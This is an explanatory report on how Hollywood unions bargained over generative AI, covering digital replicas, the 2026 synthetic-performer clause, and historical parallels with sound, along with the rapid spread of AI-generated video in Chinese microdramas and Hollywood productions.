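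### How the Screen Actors Guild won its first contract

The stars had more reason to organise by 1933. That March the studios temporarily cut pay by as much as half, and the Academy lost much of its standing among actors because it helped arrange the cuts. A small group of actors founded the Screen Actors Guild that summer. Many of the biggest stars joined in October, when a proposed federal code for the industry threatened to limit their salaries.

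The Guild received its first charter in 1935 from the Associated Actors and Artistes of America, part of the American Federation of Labor, according to SAG-AFTRA (2026). Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act the same year, but many employers ignored it until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937. Painters, make-up artists and other studio workers went on strike at the end of that month. The Guild's members then authorised a strike of their own, and in May the producers recognised the Guild and signed a contract that set minimum pay.

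Three things had changed since 1929: the stars supported the union, the law required employers to bargain with it, and another strike was already disrupting the studios. The record can't show which mattered most, but the stars' support was probably essential, since other actors had been willing to join Equity in 1929 and had failed without the stars.

### The strikes and AI terms of 2023

The DGA agreed the first AI terms without a strike. Its June 2023 contract included new provisions confirming that generative AI could not replace its members' work, Screen Daily reported.

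The writers had been on strike since May 2. When the WGA proposed limits on AI, the AMPTP had offered annual meetings about technology. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a human writer's credit or pay. A company cannot require a writer to use AI, and a writer can use it only with the company's consent. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

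SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike on July 14. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The AMPTP denied this and said its offer required consent. SAG-AFTRA suspended the strike on November 9, after its negotiating committee unanimously approved a deal.

The writers' strike lasted 148 days and the actors' 118. They overlapped for 75 days, so at least one of the two unions was on strike for 191 days.

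The actors' contract introduced what SAG-AFTRA called its first "consent and compensation guardrails" on AI. A digital replica is a computer-made performance based on an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. To make and use one, a producer generally needed the performer's consent and had to describe the intended use in reasonable detail. If the producer used the replica to create a performance in the film the actor was hired for, the actor was paid for the days the same work would have taken in person.

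The contract let a producer use a replica to alter an existing performance without new consent, as long as the result stayed within what the actor had originally performed or the script had called for. It also let the producer use a replica to dub the performance into another language without new consent.

Critics within the union saw a weakness in individual consent, because a producer could ask for it when hiring someone. An actor with no other offers might agree to a replica for fear of losing the job, while a star could refuse. Equity's demand for consent to voice doubles would have had the same problem, because a studio that could not freely override an actor's refusal could still hire someone who would consent.

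Producers usually have nobody to ask for consent when they use a synthetic performer, so the 2023 contract instead required them to notify the union and bargain over any appropriate payment. Neither requirement let the union veto the use of a synthetic performer.

AI was only one of the issues in the strikes. SAG-AFTRA (2023) valued the new pay and benefit funding in its contract at more than $1 billion, so performers did not go 118 days without work for the AI terms alone. The writers' gains over the AMPTP's original offer suggest that striking helped, although the directors had obtained a more general promise without striking.

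### The video game agreement of 2025

Video game performers work under a separate contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, and went on strike over AI in July 2024. Many of them provide movement rather than a recognisable face or voice. An actor may wear sensors while running or falling, and the game company applies the recorded movement to an invented character. The union wanted its AI protections to cover this work, and said the companies had left some movement performers out of their offer.

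The strike lasted almost 11 months. In July 2025 about 95% of those voting approved an agreement that required consent and disclosure when a company used a digital replica. It also let performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company could not use their replicas to generate new material. Pay rose by about 15% on ratification. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) reports that the full text did not reach outside lawyers until around the new year.

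A dispute during the strike showed why a performer's consent may not satisfy the union. James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader in *Star Wars*, had agreed before his death to let a digital version of his voice continue the role. When the game *Fortnite* introduced an AI Vader in May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the NLRB accusing the company of replacing human voice work without notice or bargaining. *La IA divide a Hollywood* (Montañez Romero, 2026) reported in November that Crabtree-Ireland still cites Jones as an example of an authorised replica.

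The two positions are compatible. Jones could decide how his own voice was used, but his consent did not protect the actors who might otherwise have been paid to imitate Vader. A union that wants to protect those jobs has to bargain for them separately.

### Digital replicas in the 2026 film and television contract

SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP negotiated from February 9 to March 15, 2026 and again from April 27 to May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The contract took effect on July 1 and runs until June 30, 2030. According to the union's summary, excerpted by the Association of Talent Agents, much of the contract's AI language closes gaps in the 2023 terms.

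| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary film footage | Did not expressly say that a replica made without a scan had full protection | Gives it the same protection as one made with a scan |
| Alterations that stay within the script | Did not say which version of the script counted | Counts only a script the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene |
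| Dubbing into another language | Did not require consent | Requires consent for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |

The script rule prevents a producer from rewriting a scene after filming and then claiming the altered performance is "as scripted". The dubbing rule will take longer to have an effect, because a film that starts shooting in June 2027 can still use a replica for dubbing without consent.

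A producer must now have a business reason it can explain before asking to scan a performer. The producer does not have to volunteer that reason when hiring the performer. The rule may discourage routine scanning of everybody on a set, but it does not help an actor who is afraid to refuse.

A producer must also limit access to a replica and protect it from copying. If the producer transfers the replica to another company, the producer remains responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the new owner and the new owner accepts the contract's protections in writing. The union has 21 days to respond to a request for approval and cannot unreasonably refuse.

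The contract also restricts the use of replicas during a strike, much as the video game agreement did. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes this as a ban on using replicas to replace striking performers. The union's summary describes a narrower ban that applies only where a use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work, so a studio might still alter finished performances within the original script. The summary lists no similar ban on synthetic performers, which a studio might want to use if actors went on strike in 2030.

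### The synthetic performer clause

The 2026 contract shortens "synthetic performer" to "Synthetic" and defines the term narrowly. A Synthetic is a character that the producer made with generative AI, without hiring a human for the role. It is intended to look like a real human performer and gives that impression, but it is not recognisable as any identifiable performer, and no human provides its voice.

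A producer could therefore avoid the definition of a synthetic performer by hiring an actor to voice a generated face and body. That actor would have a job, but the producer would no longer need anyone to appear on camera. The synthetic performer clause apparently would not apply, though other parts of the contract might.

If a character does meet the definition, the clause works in four steps.

1. **Notice.** The producer tells the union that it wants to use the synthetic performer.
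2. **Bargaining.** The two sides negotiate on a fixed schedule. The union's summary calls the schedule "strict" but gives no number of days.
3. **Justification.** The producer must show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" to the film. Because a digital replica can count as a human performance here, the comparison is with what a replica could do as well as with an actor on set.
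4. **Arbitration.** If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned.

Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that he expected the process to take about a month. The same article reports that the contract has no agreed definition of "significant additional value".

The producers also accepted a general principle "strongly favoring human performances". They stated that they "do not intend" to use synthetic performers in human roles without the additional value. An intention is normally weaker than a prohibition, but the union can bring an arbitration claim if a producer violates this commitment, so the difference may be small.

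### One casting decision

Suppose a studio film has a character who is a mountain guide and speaks in several scenes. A human actor would work for four days and cost $8,000, with $5,000 in pay and $3,000 in travel and other expenses. The producer could generate the whole part for $1,000 and save $7,000.

The guide would look human, resemble no particular actor and have a generated voice, so the clause would apply. The producer would have to notify the union about a month before needing a final decision. If the mountain scenes were due to start in two weeks, the producer might be better off hiring an actor.

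In the negotiations, the producer might say that the fall is too dangerous for an actor. The union could reply that an actor should play the guide in the earlier scenes and that actor's digital replica should take the fall. Crabtree-Ireland sees little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do, and if an arbitrator agreed, the safety argument would fail.

The producer might then argue that the $7,000 adds "value to the motion picture" because it could pay for better effects elsewhere in the film. The parties left that phrase undefined. It sounds more like a creative benefit than a lower budget, but money can improve a film. The union would certainly resist this reading, because almost any synthetic performer that was cheaper than a human would then meet the standard.

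If the two sides did not agree, the producer could apparently use the synthetic guide anyway and risk arbitration. Damages limited to the actor's pay would be a poor deterrent. Even if the producer were certain to lose and pay $5,000, it would still be $2,000 better off, before legal fees.

A larger award could change the result. With a 50% chance of losing, the expected cost would exceed the $7,000 saving if the likely award were above $14,000, or 2.8 times the actor's pay. With a 20% chance, the award would have to exceed $35,000. The deterrent therefore depends on both how strictly arbitrators read the phrase and how much they award.

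The producer's justification would be stronger if the guide were an artificial being that only looked human. Crabtree-Ireland himself has cited a synthetic character as one reason a producer might want a synthetic performer. But a film-maker could rewrite a human part as an artificial one to strengthen the justification.

### Whether uncertainty deters studios

The union argues that the lack of a definition helps actors. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that a producer's uncertainty about the arbitrator "is itself a deterrent". A fixed list of permitted uses might also become outdated during a four-year contract. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thought bargaining over actual projects could help the parties write more concrete rules next time.

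Some union members drew the opposite conclusion. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that they warned studios would face little constraint and asked for tighter limits. It also says the union can't strike over the issue until 2030. If a studio decides in 2027 that synthetic performers save enough money to justify paying the occasional award, the union will have to rely on arbitration for three years.

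Uncertainty probably does more to discourage studios from using a synthetic performer in a small role than in a large one. No studio is likely to risk a month's delay and a legal dispute to save $7,000 on an actor playing a mountain guide. A studio that could save several million dollars by replacing the lead actor might take that risk, though it would also have to consider how other actors and the audience would react.

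The deterrent could also fade after the first few decisions. If an arbitrator awarded $6,000 for the guide, other producers would know roughly what a violation cost and could budget for it. A large award would strengthen the deterrent and might lead lawyers to advise against using synthetic performers altogether. Studios have some control over which cases come first, since they can begin with a use that is easy to defend.

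The union first wanted a fixed charge, the "Tilly Tax", so uncertainty was its second choice. Crabtree-Ireland's argument may still be right, but he made it while asking members to approve the deal.

### Directors and generated footage

The DGA's 2026 agreement focuses on who controls generated footage. DGA (2026) announced that the contract "establishes Director's control" over such footage, renews the 2023 promise that a person will do members' work, and creates an employer-funded training programme. A studio negotiating with a director must also disclose whether and how it will use AI on the project, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Like the WGA, the DGA will receive notice of some licences for AI training.

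The DGA's guidance for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), summarises the new rule as "footage is footage". A director has the same creative rights over a scene whether a camera or a computer produces it. The employer cannot use generative AI in connection with the creative elements of a film or programme without consulting the director.

A duty to consult is weaker than a requirement for consent, because a studio could listen to the director's objections to a generated crowd and still order one. However, the director would then oversee the footage, so the studio could not have another department or an outside company make the scene without the director's involvement. Disclosure before hiring may help more, because a director who dislikes the plan can turn the job down. As with actors, this is much easier for someone with other offers.

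These terms cost the studios relatively little, since a film would have a director anyway. They do less for the assistant directors and unit production managers whom the DGA also represents. Assistant directors organise the cast and crew during a shoot, and a generated scene may not need a shoot. The terms promise that a person will do these jobs but, like IATSE's AI terms, do not guarantee as many days of work.

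The guild's right to consultation comes from its existing creative rights, which already required employers to include directors in decisions about special photographic processes. Extending this right to a new technology was probably easier than creating a new one. SAG-AFTRA had no comparable right over roles that nobody had played, which may help explain why its clause is much more complicated.

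The writers' 2026 agreement also kept regular meetings at which the WGA can ask companies about their use of AI, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers. The firm expects the unions to keep asking for more control over how companies use AI.

### The votes and the first five months

SAG-AFTRA reported that its members approved the 2026 film and television contract on June 4 with 91.42% of returned ballots. Turnout was 19.3%, compared with about 38% in 2023, when about 78% voted in favour. Although approval among voters rose, the share of all eligible members who voted in favour fell from about 30% to about 18%.

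Neither the high approval nor the low turnout reliably measures support for the synthetic performer clause. Members were voting on the whole contract, including a pension merger and wage increases of 3% a year. Dalton also reported that everybody had expected ratification and that there had been little drama in the negotiations, so members may not have felt that their votes mattered.

The directors approved their contract on June 25. Their leaders told members that it had passed "overwhelmingly" (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*). The television animation contracts that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in October also expanded AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

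In July, within days of the new contract taking effect, the London studio Particle6 announced the first prominent film to raise the issue, a comedy-drama called *Misaligned* starring its computer-made actress, Tilly Norwood. SAG-AFTRA had objected to Norwood since September 2025, when the character first drew wide attention. The union says she is "not an actor" and has warned producers who signed its contract that they must give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*).

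*Misaligned* may never test the clause. The contract binds only producers who have signed it, and a London company making its own film may not need to sign. Norwood will also play an AI being with "no real body", which is close to Crabtree-Ireland's example of a synthetic character. A Hollywood studio that wanted a synthetic performer to play an ordinary human would find that much harder to justify.

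There appear to be no public reports of a notice or an arbitration under the clause between July and early December 2026. This fits both the union's claim that the clause deters studios and the studios' claim during the negotiations that their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Notices and settlements may also stay private. Five months is too short to tell these explanations apart, particularly since many of the films and programmes in production then had probably been cast before the clause took effect.

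## How long terms take to arrive

Film unions signed contract terms on sound about two years after *Don Juan* (1926), but they won their first AI terms in 2023, the same year text-to-video tools went on sale. Bargaining early has helped unions establish that a new kind of work belongs to their members, but it has also tended to set low pay for that work.

### Dates and intervals

The figures in brackets give the time since first commercial use. A lasting formula here means a rule on pay or staffing that survived at least ten years of renewals.

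| Technology | First commercial use | Majority adoption | First dispute | First contract term | First lasting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | August 1926 | About August 1930 (4 years) | By 1927 (about 1 year) | September 1928 (2 years) | September 1943 (17 years) |
| Colour | 1932 | 1950s or later (about 20 years or more) | None known | None known | None known |
| Digital editing | 1989 | Mid to late 1990s (5 to 10 years) | None known | None known | None known |
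| Digital visual effects | 1993 | Unknown | About 2006 (13 years) | January 2000 (7 years) | None |
| Generative video | 2023 | Not yet | May 2023 (under 6 months) | June 2023 (under 6 months) | None yet |

The best adoption dates are for sound. In August 1927, the United States had 140 sound machines in operation. By January 1929, 1,300 theatres had the equipment, and by January 1931, 13,128 of 21,993 (60%) did. If theatres converted at a steady pace between the last two dates, half of them had sound by about August 1930. Conversion may have slowed during the Depression, in which case the halfway point came somewhat earlier.

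The first dispute over sound was the St. Louis musicians' strike at the Grand Central, which began in 1927 or earlier. In September 1928 the St. Louis musicians and the New York projectionists both signed contracts with terms on sound, but neither set of terms lasted. The table therefore uses the royalty that Decca agreed to pay on records in 1943. That royalty did not cover film sound, so 17 years understates the wait. Cinema musicians never won a lasting formula for the films that replaced them.

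The dates for colour and digital editing are rough estimates, because there is no good count of how quickly studios adopted them. For visual effects, the first dispute is the *Battlestar Galactica* crew's request for union help, and the first term comes from letters about IATSE's agreement with The Secret Lab. Industrial Light & Magic may have had an earlier union contract. If only effects crews employed directly by the major studios are counted, the first contract came in 2025, about 32 years after *Jurassic Park*.

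By any of these measures, the AI terms came unusually early. The writers went on strike in May 2023, and the directors agreed their AI terms in June. But the 2023 contracts covered AI in general, and digital copies of actors are older than generative video. *Rogue One* recreated the late Peter Cushing in December 2016, and counting from then, the actors' replica terms took seven years.

The St. Louis musicians and New York projectionists signed their sound contracts early in the technology's adoption, when no more than about 6% of American cinemas had sound equipment.

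### Why employers wait and why early terms last

According to TheWrap, studios have always been reluctant to accept contract language on a technology without an established use, and this reluctance led to the 2023 deadlock over AI. In 2026, studios cited the lack of an established use when they refused a charge on synthetic performers.

Suppose a new market brings the studios $10 million a year and a union wants an extra 1% of it. The dispute is over $100,000 a year, which is hardly worth a strike. If the market grows to $1 billion, the same 1% is worth $10 million a year. A studio that expects this growth has good reason to refuse even when the present cost is trivial. If the union waits until members can see the money, both sides will have more at stake.

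Once the parties agree on a rate, it tends to stay in place, as the home-video formula did. Writers and actors later accepted lower rates for streaming than for older markets, partly because the studios said they needed financial flexibility to invest in a small new business. RightsTech's *Fool Me Twice?* argues that these two experiences explain why the unions were so determined to deal with AI early.

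However, early terms do not always last. The St. Louis musicians' 1928 contract ran for only one year, after which the owners could do without an orchestra. The home-video formula lasted because the studios wanted to keep it and the writers could not force them to change it. Early terms are therefore most likely to survive when they suit the side with more bargaining power at renewal.

### The 2007–08 writers' strike

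The WGA went on strike in November 2007, mainly over pay for films and programmes on the internet. Netflix had begun streaming that year, and most viewers still watched broadcast television, cable or DVDs. The strike lasted 100 days by WGA East's count. In United Hollywood's *Letter from Presidents with Deal* (2008), the guild's leaders told members that they had shut down nearly all scripted production but that continuing the struggle would be "exhausting".

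The writers won jurisdiction over writing for the internet, residuals for reuse online and the right to inspect company records every quarter. WGA's *How the Web Was Won* sets the new terms beside the companies' earlier ones:

- **Permanent downloads.** The rates rose from 0.3% and 0.36% of the distributor's receipts to 0.65% and 0.7%. The earlier rates were those for DVDs.
- **Download rentals.** The rate stayed at 1.2%.
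- **Promotion.** The companies had wanted to stream complete programmes with advertisements and call it promotion, for which they would owe nothing. The contract limited free use to clips.

Sustar (2008) reported in *Writers win gains from studios* that writers also won 2% of the distributor's receipts when a new television programme was streamed, but only from the third year of the contract. The terms were weaker for programmes made specifically for the internet. The residual for original programmes streamed free with advertisements remained negotiable, according to Next TV's *Tentative WGA Pact Sets New-Media Residuals*.

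The strike was only partly responsible for the terms. The directors reached their own agreement in January 2008 without striking, although they probably benefited from bargaining while the writers had stopped production. The DGA said the agreement established jurisdiction over internet programmes, set residuals for streaming with advertisements and essentially doubled the rate for paid downloads. In 2023 the directors again reached a deal during a writers' strike, agreeing the first AI terms a month after it began.

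The WGA considers the 2008 contract a success, and its *Today in Guild History* says the contract laid the groundwork for bargaining over streaming "years before the technology took hold". The guild used its jurisdiction to win minimum pay for high-budget streaming series in 2014, and better residuals in 2017 and 2020. RightsTech is less favourable about the rates, which writers and actors came to regard as too low once streaming became a main market. The writers needed another strike in 2023, 15 years after the 2008 contract, to get a bonus for successful streaming programmes.

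Both accounts can be right. Without jurisdiction, the WGA would have had to fight for the right to represent streaming writers after the streaming companies had grown large. But its members still earned less because the union agreed prices before anyone knew how big streaming would become.

The 2008 download rates have lasted. The crews' 2024 IATSE contract requires studios to pay the health and pension plans 1.62% of receipts from the first permanent downloads, then 2.925% for films and 3.15% for television programmes. These rates are 4.5 times the writers' 0.36%, 0.65% and 0.7%.

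The crews' contract has a "sunset clause" meant to keep these terms temporary. It says the internet business is still in a period of "exploration, experimentation and innovation", so the terms expire with the contract and the parties must negotiate new ones. The article covers internet platforms known as of August 2009, yet the 2024 contract still includes both the payments and the sunset clause. An expiry date gives a union a chance to demand better terms, but it doesn't give the union the bargaining power to get them.

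### Four years without a new contract

The contracts of the writers, directors and actors all expire within two months of one another in 2030.

| Contract | Expires |
|---|---|
| IATSE Basic Agreement and Animation Guild master agreement | July 31, 2027 |
| IATSE Local 52, New York studio mechanics | September 30, 2027 |
| SAG-AFTRA commercials contracts | 2028 |
| WGA film and television contract | May 1, 2030 |
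| SAG-AFTRA and DGA film and television contracts | June 30, 2030 |

Three-year terms have been customary in Hollywood since the 1940s. TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* says they helped the unions keep up with television, home video and streaming. Union contracts last five years in baseball and ten in American football. The writers gave up their three-year term for a four-year one in exchange for health funding, and Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) calls the extra year their central concession.

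Before the actors settled, labour insiders had expected SAG-AFTRA to refuse a fourth year, because it negotiates several contracts that influence one another. One of these, the 2025 commercials deal, runs for three years, so its fixed charge for synthetic performers in advertisements first comes up for renewal in 2028. If the charge survives and advertisers have paid it regularly, the union could use that record as evidence with the studios in 2030.

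Almost the whole transition to sound took place within four years. A four-year contract signed in August 1927, when 140 machines were in operation, would have expired in August 1931. By then at least 13,000 cinemas had sound, and about half the country's theatre musicians had lost those jobs.

Generative video could spread more slowly, since studios have to fit it into productions and persuade audiences to accept it. But the software has developed quickly so far, from short clips in 2023 to finished footage in a Netflix series about two years later, and the 2026 contracts last twice that long. Business plans can also fail within one contract. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had collapsed by the time the writers settled, so detailed rules written around it would already have been out of date.

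### What the unions can do before 2030

A contract can include a reopener, a clause that lets the parties renegotiate one subject before the whole agreement expires. The Writers Guild of America's published summary lists no such clause for AI. Writers have regular meetings and a right to be notified when a studio licenses their work for some kinds of AI training, but neither requires a studio to accept new terms.

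The actors have more scope to bargain during the contract because producers must negotiate with them before using a synthetic performer in a human role. Several such negotiations could establish working rules before 2030, but each would start only when a producer gave notice and would cover only one production.

The actors also agreed a trigger based on how widely studios use a new format. The union can ask to discuss terms if an AMPTP company begins making, on "more than an experimental basis", vertical programmes, which are short dramas designed for phone screens. In the meantime, these programmes come under an existing agreement for internet productions, which lets the two sides negotiate rates freely and omits many normal protections. If the talks fail, the union can only publish recommendations for people negotiating their own deals, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

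A similar trigger for generative video could answer the studios' objection that a use is still hypothetical. The parties could agree now to start bargaining when, say, 5% of a studio's finished shots come from the software. They would need a reliable count, and the union would need some penalty if the studio refused to agree, both of which the vertical programme clause lacks.

The crews have the most frequent meetings, which the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024) described as a way to revisit AI guidelines during the contract. If the union asks, each company must meet with it every quarter and identify significant AI tools the company uses or plans to use that may affect members. That allows up to 12 meetings with each company over three years. The union can also request industry-wide meetings twice a year, but in those the companies only have to discuss information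 that is already public.

IATSE can learn from these meetings how AI has affected jobs, but they do not let it stop a studio from using an AI system. The information may therefore be most useful when the contract expires and the crews can threaten to strike.

### The 2027 crew and animation talks

The crews will be the first of the large film unions to renegotiate their AI terms after the 2026 contracts. Under the Basic Agreement, either side can request new talks if it sends detailed proposals by May 1, 2027. Negotiations must then begin within 30 days, which could leave only two months before that contract and the Animation Guild's expire.

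The studios will find it harder than in 2023 to argue that it is too early to discuss AI. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) describes a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that nearly 30 of 250 open positions at the main studios, or about 12%, related to AI at the end of June 2026. The studios are therefore hiring for AI work, though some of the positions may have nothing to do with video, and job advertisements do not show how many shots the studios generate.

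IATSE's preparations are visible mainly in its appointments and research. Jillian Arnold, its new technology officer, will take part in contract negotiations, the Labor Heritage Foundation reports. She will also work across the US-Canada border. John Lewis, who directs the union's Canadian affairs, told IATSE that companies may introduce some AI tools in one country but not the other. Arnold's experience could help negotiators ask for more specific terms than they did in 2024.

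IATSE's research partnership with the Mozilla Foundation may produce results too late to help much. The union announced it less than five months before the deadline for proposals. The study will cover jobs, working conditions and privacy, but the announcement gives no date for results. Even a small survey of which crafts have lost days of work would be useful if the union had it by spring.

The outcome will affect some workers outside the main contract. Apple Studios' visual effects workers won their first IATSE agreement in October 2026, with terms on AI. Their annual increases in minimum pay will match those in the Basic Agreement, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract* (2026). The New York studio mechanics' contract expires two months after that of the West Coast crews, according to IATSE Local 52's *Feature and Television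 Production Contract with Major Producers*. This could make a joint strike in August difficult.

The length of the next crew contract may matter almost as much as its AI terms. A three-year agreement would expire on July 31, 2030, a month after the actors' and directors' contracts and three months after the writers'. The unions could coordinate their demands and threaten to stop most production that summer. A four-year agreement would last until 2031. The studios therefore have a reason to offer the crews' union, IATSE, money for a fourth year, as they did with the writers, and the union has a reason to ask for a lot.

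## How generative video differs from the earlier technologies

By December 2026, generative video had replaced live filming across most of one market, the short phone dramas that Chinese companies make by the thousand. Hollywood studios used it mainly for parts of otherwise conventional films and programmes. China therefore offers the best evidence that generative video differs from earlier film technologies, while the strongest support for the view that it resembles them comes from Hollywood.

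### What film-makers have made with it

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* appears to be the first major feature in American cinemas with only AI-generated images. It opened at a Los Angeles theatre on December 4, 2026, with human voices and music, and should reach more cinemas in January, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). China's first such film, *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, opened in October. AFP's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026) reports that its voices were also synthetic. Its makers generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images, according to Chen (2026), in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*. The film runs about 100 minutes, so they generated about 12,000 images per minute of film.

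AI companies have produced features much faster. Higgsfield AI, which sells video tools, hired a human screenwriter and licensed celebrities' likenesses for *The Cully Hill Boys*, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). The film site World of Reel describes an earlier Higgsfield feature, *Hell Grind*. The photography site Fstoppers reports that the London company Fountain 0 announced *Odysseus: The Fall* three days before Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* opened.

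| Film | People | Time | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | About 31 | 1 year | Not given | Inquisitr |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | Nearly 100 | Over 2 years | $1.5 million | AFP |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | Not given | 4 weeks | $2 million | Semafor |
| *Hell Grind* | 15 | 14 days | Under $500,000 | World of Reel |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | Largely 1 | 3 months | Mid five figures | Fstoppers |

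Most of these figures come from the makers, some of whom sell AI software. The amount of work also varies widely. If all 31 people on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* worked 60-hour weeks for a full year, they put in about 97,000 hours in total. The *Hell Grind* team would have worked about 2,500 hours even at 12 hours a day. Quality may explain part of the gap, since World of Reel wrote that *Hell Grind* looked more like a technology demonstration than a film.

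Much of the labour in generative video goes into repeated attempts. According to Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone in 242 hours and generated 3,229 shots. That is an average of one shot every four and a half minutes.

Netflix has published some of the fullest figures from an established studio. Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that about 300 Netflix titles had used generative AI in 2026 by mid-July, mostly in post-production. Productions used it to improve crowd scenes, opening shots and historical battles. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that 17 minutes of the five-part documentary *The American Experiment* were made with AI in half the usual time and at half the usual cost. If each episode ran for 50 minutes, that was about 7% of the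 series. The total of 300 shows how widely the tools have spread but not how much work they did, because a title counts whether AI contributed one shot or a hundred, and IBC, a broadcasting trade body, reports that the uses included early concept work.

Other films combine generated settings with well-known actors. *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot, used generated sets and reduced its budget from $300 million to $70 million, according to the newsletter Generative AI Art's *Hollywood's First AI Feature Film Is Heading to Cannes*. But nobody made the $300 million version, and a film about bitcoin might never have raised that much. Such claims are poor evidence of how many jobs AI replaced.

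Chinese microdramas are phone serials with episodes of about 90 seconds. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the roughly 120,000 released in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, and that one can cost as little as $3,000 to make. Generated actors are now moving from these dramas into Chinese advertising, where producers find them cheaper and easier to control, according to *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (China Daily, 2026).

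### One tool for many crafts

Sound eliminated the work of cinema musicians and required more of projectionists. Hannan expects AI's effects on film to be more pervasive, because it could disrupt the work of writers, technical crew and actors. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes a system that scripts, storyboards, generates and revises microdramas. Former animators, cinematographers and effects artists are helping to build it.

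Some film-makers see more continuity with earlier technologies. Zack London, who directed *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, calls the technology "a new form of CGI". In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, the actor and director Ben Affleck describes AI as part of a progression from the invention of moving pictures through digital cameras and motion capture. He was announcing the sale of his own AI company to Netflix, so he had a reason to make the change sound familiar.

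The films suggest that AI has affected some crafts much more than others. Their makers often kept human writers and voices but used AI to generate what would otherwise have required a shoot, including sets, lighting, camera movements and the actors' bodies. *Critterz*, an animated feature whose producers planned to make it for $30 million in nine months, rather than the usual three years, also has human voices and original artwork, according to TechRadar's *This new OpenAI-backed movie has a budget of just $30 million*. On-set crews would therefore be more exposed than writers for now. Voice actors may soon be exposed too, since *Sanxingdui* and most new microdramas already do without them.

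The range of jobs generative video could do matters for bargaining because unions have often relied on one another. The musicians at Chicago's Illinois playhouse won in 1928 because the stagehands walked out with them. If software can produce a scene's camera work, sets and effects, a walkout by those crews would no longer stop the scene from being made. But the unions now have more reason to cooperate than they did when sound arrived, because sound made projectionists better off while musicians lost their jobs.

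### How fast it has spread

Generative video spread through Chinese microdramas faster than sound spread through American cinemas. American cinemas had 140 sound machines in August 1927, and 60% of theatres had sound by January 1931. Almost no new Chinese microdramas were AI-generated in early 2025, but more than 95% were a year later, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China's filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn't finished* (2026). Chinese companies launched about 1,600 AI microdramas a day in the first half of 2026, according to government figures in *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026).

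The two percentages measure different things. A cinema with sound equipment could dismiss its orchestra for every film it showed, whereas a $3,000 serial that nobody watches adds as much to a count of new microdramas as a hit does. Still, the speed is plausible because a microdrama company could switch to AI between one production and the next, while engineers had to equip every cinema separately for sound.

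Feature films have changed more slowly. Text-to-video tools went on sale in 2023, and the first major fully generated feature reached American cinemas near the end of 2026. By late 1929, a similar length of time after *Don Juan*, sound was already well on its way to replacing silent film. So far, Hollywood's use of AI for parts of a production looks more like the spread of digital editing, which changed work inside productions before it changed what audiences noticed.

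Particular products have also failed. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would discontinue its video generator, Sora, six months after launching an app for it. Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI also ended, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Sora's closure did little to slow the technology. JoBlo's *OpenAI shutting down Sora video app* notes that ByteDance had already released Seedance 2.0, which became known for a realistic video of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Studios similarly stopped using discs for sound but kept making talkies.

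### The price of entry

In the late 1920s a cinema had to spend $9,000 to $15,000 on sound equipment, and unions knew which cinemas to picket. Generative video can be made by a very small team. Three people made the Chinese AI series *The Inverse Zone*, and each of its first three episodes received more than a million likes. In *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026), one of the three, Hu Hai, says live-action costs had previously kept small teams out. The brothers behind Fountain 0, who were first-time film-makers, call this "democratization" in a press release carried by Morningstar. Their earlier AI feature, *Dreams of Violets*, got into the Tribeca Festival.

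A union has little leverage over such producers because they have signed no contract, may employ nobody, and could keep working during a strike by Hollywood crews.

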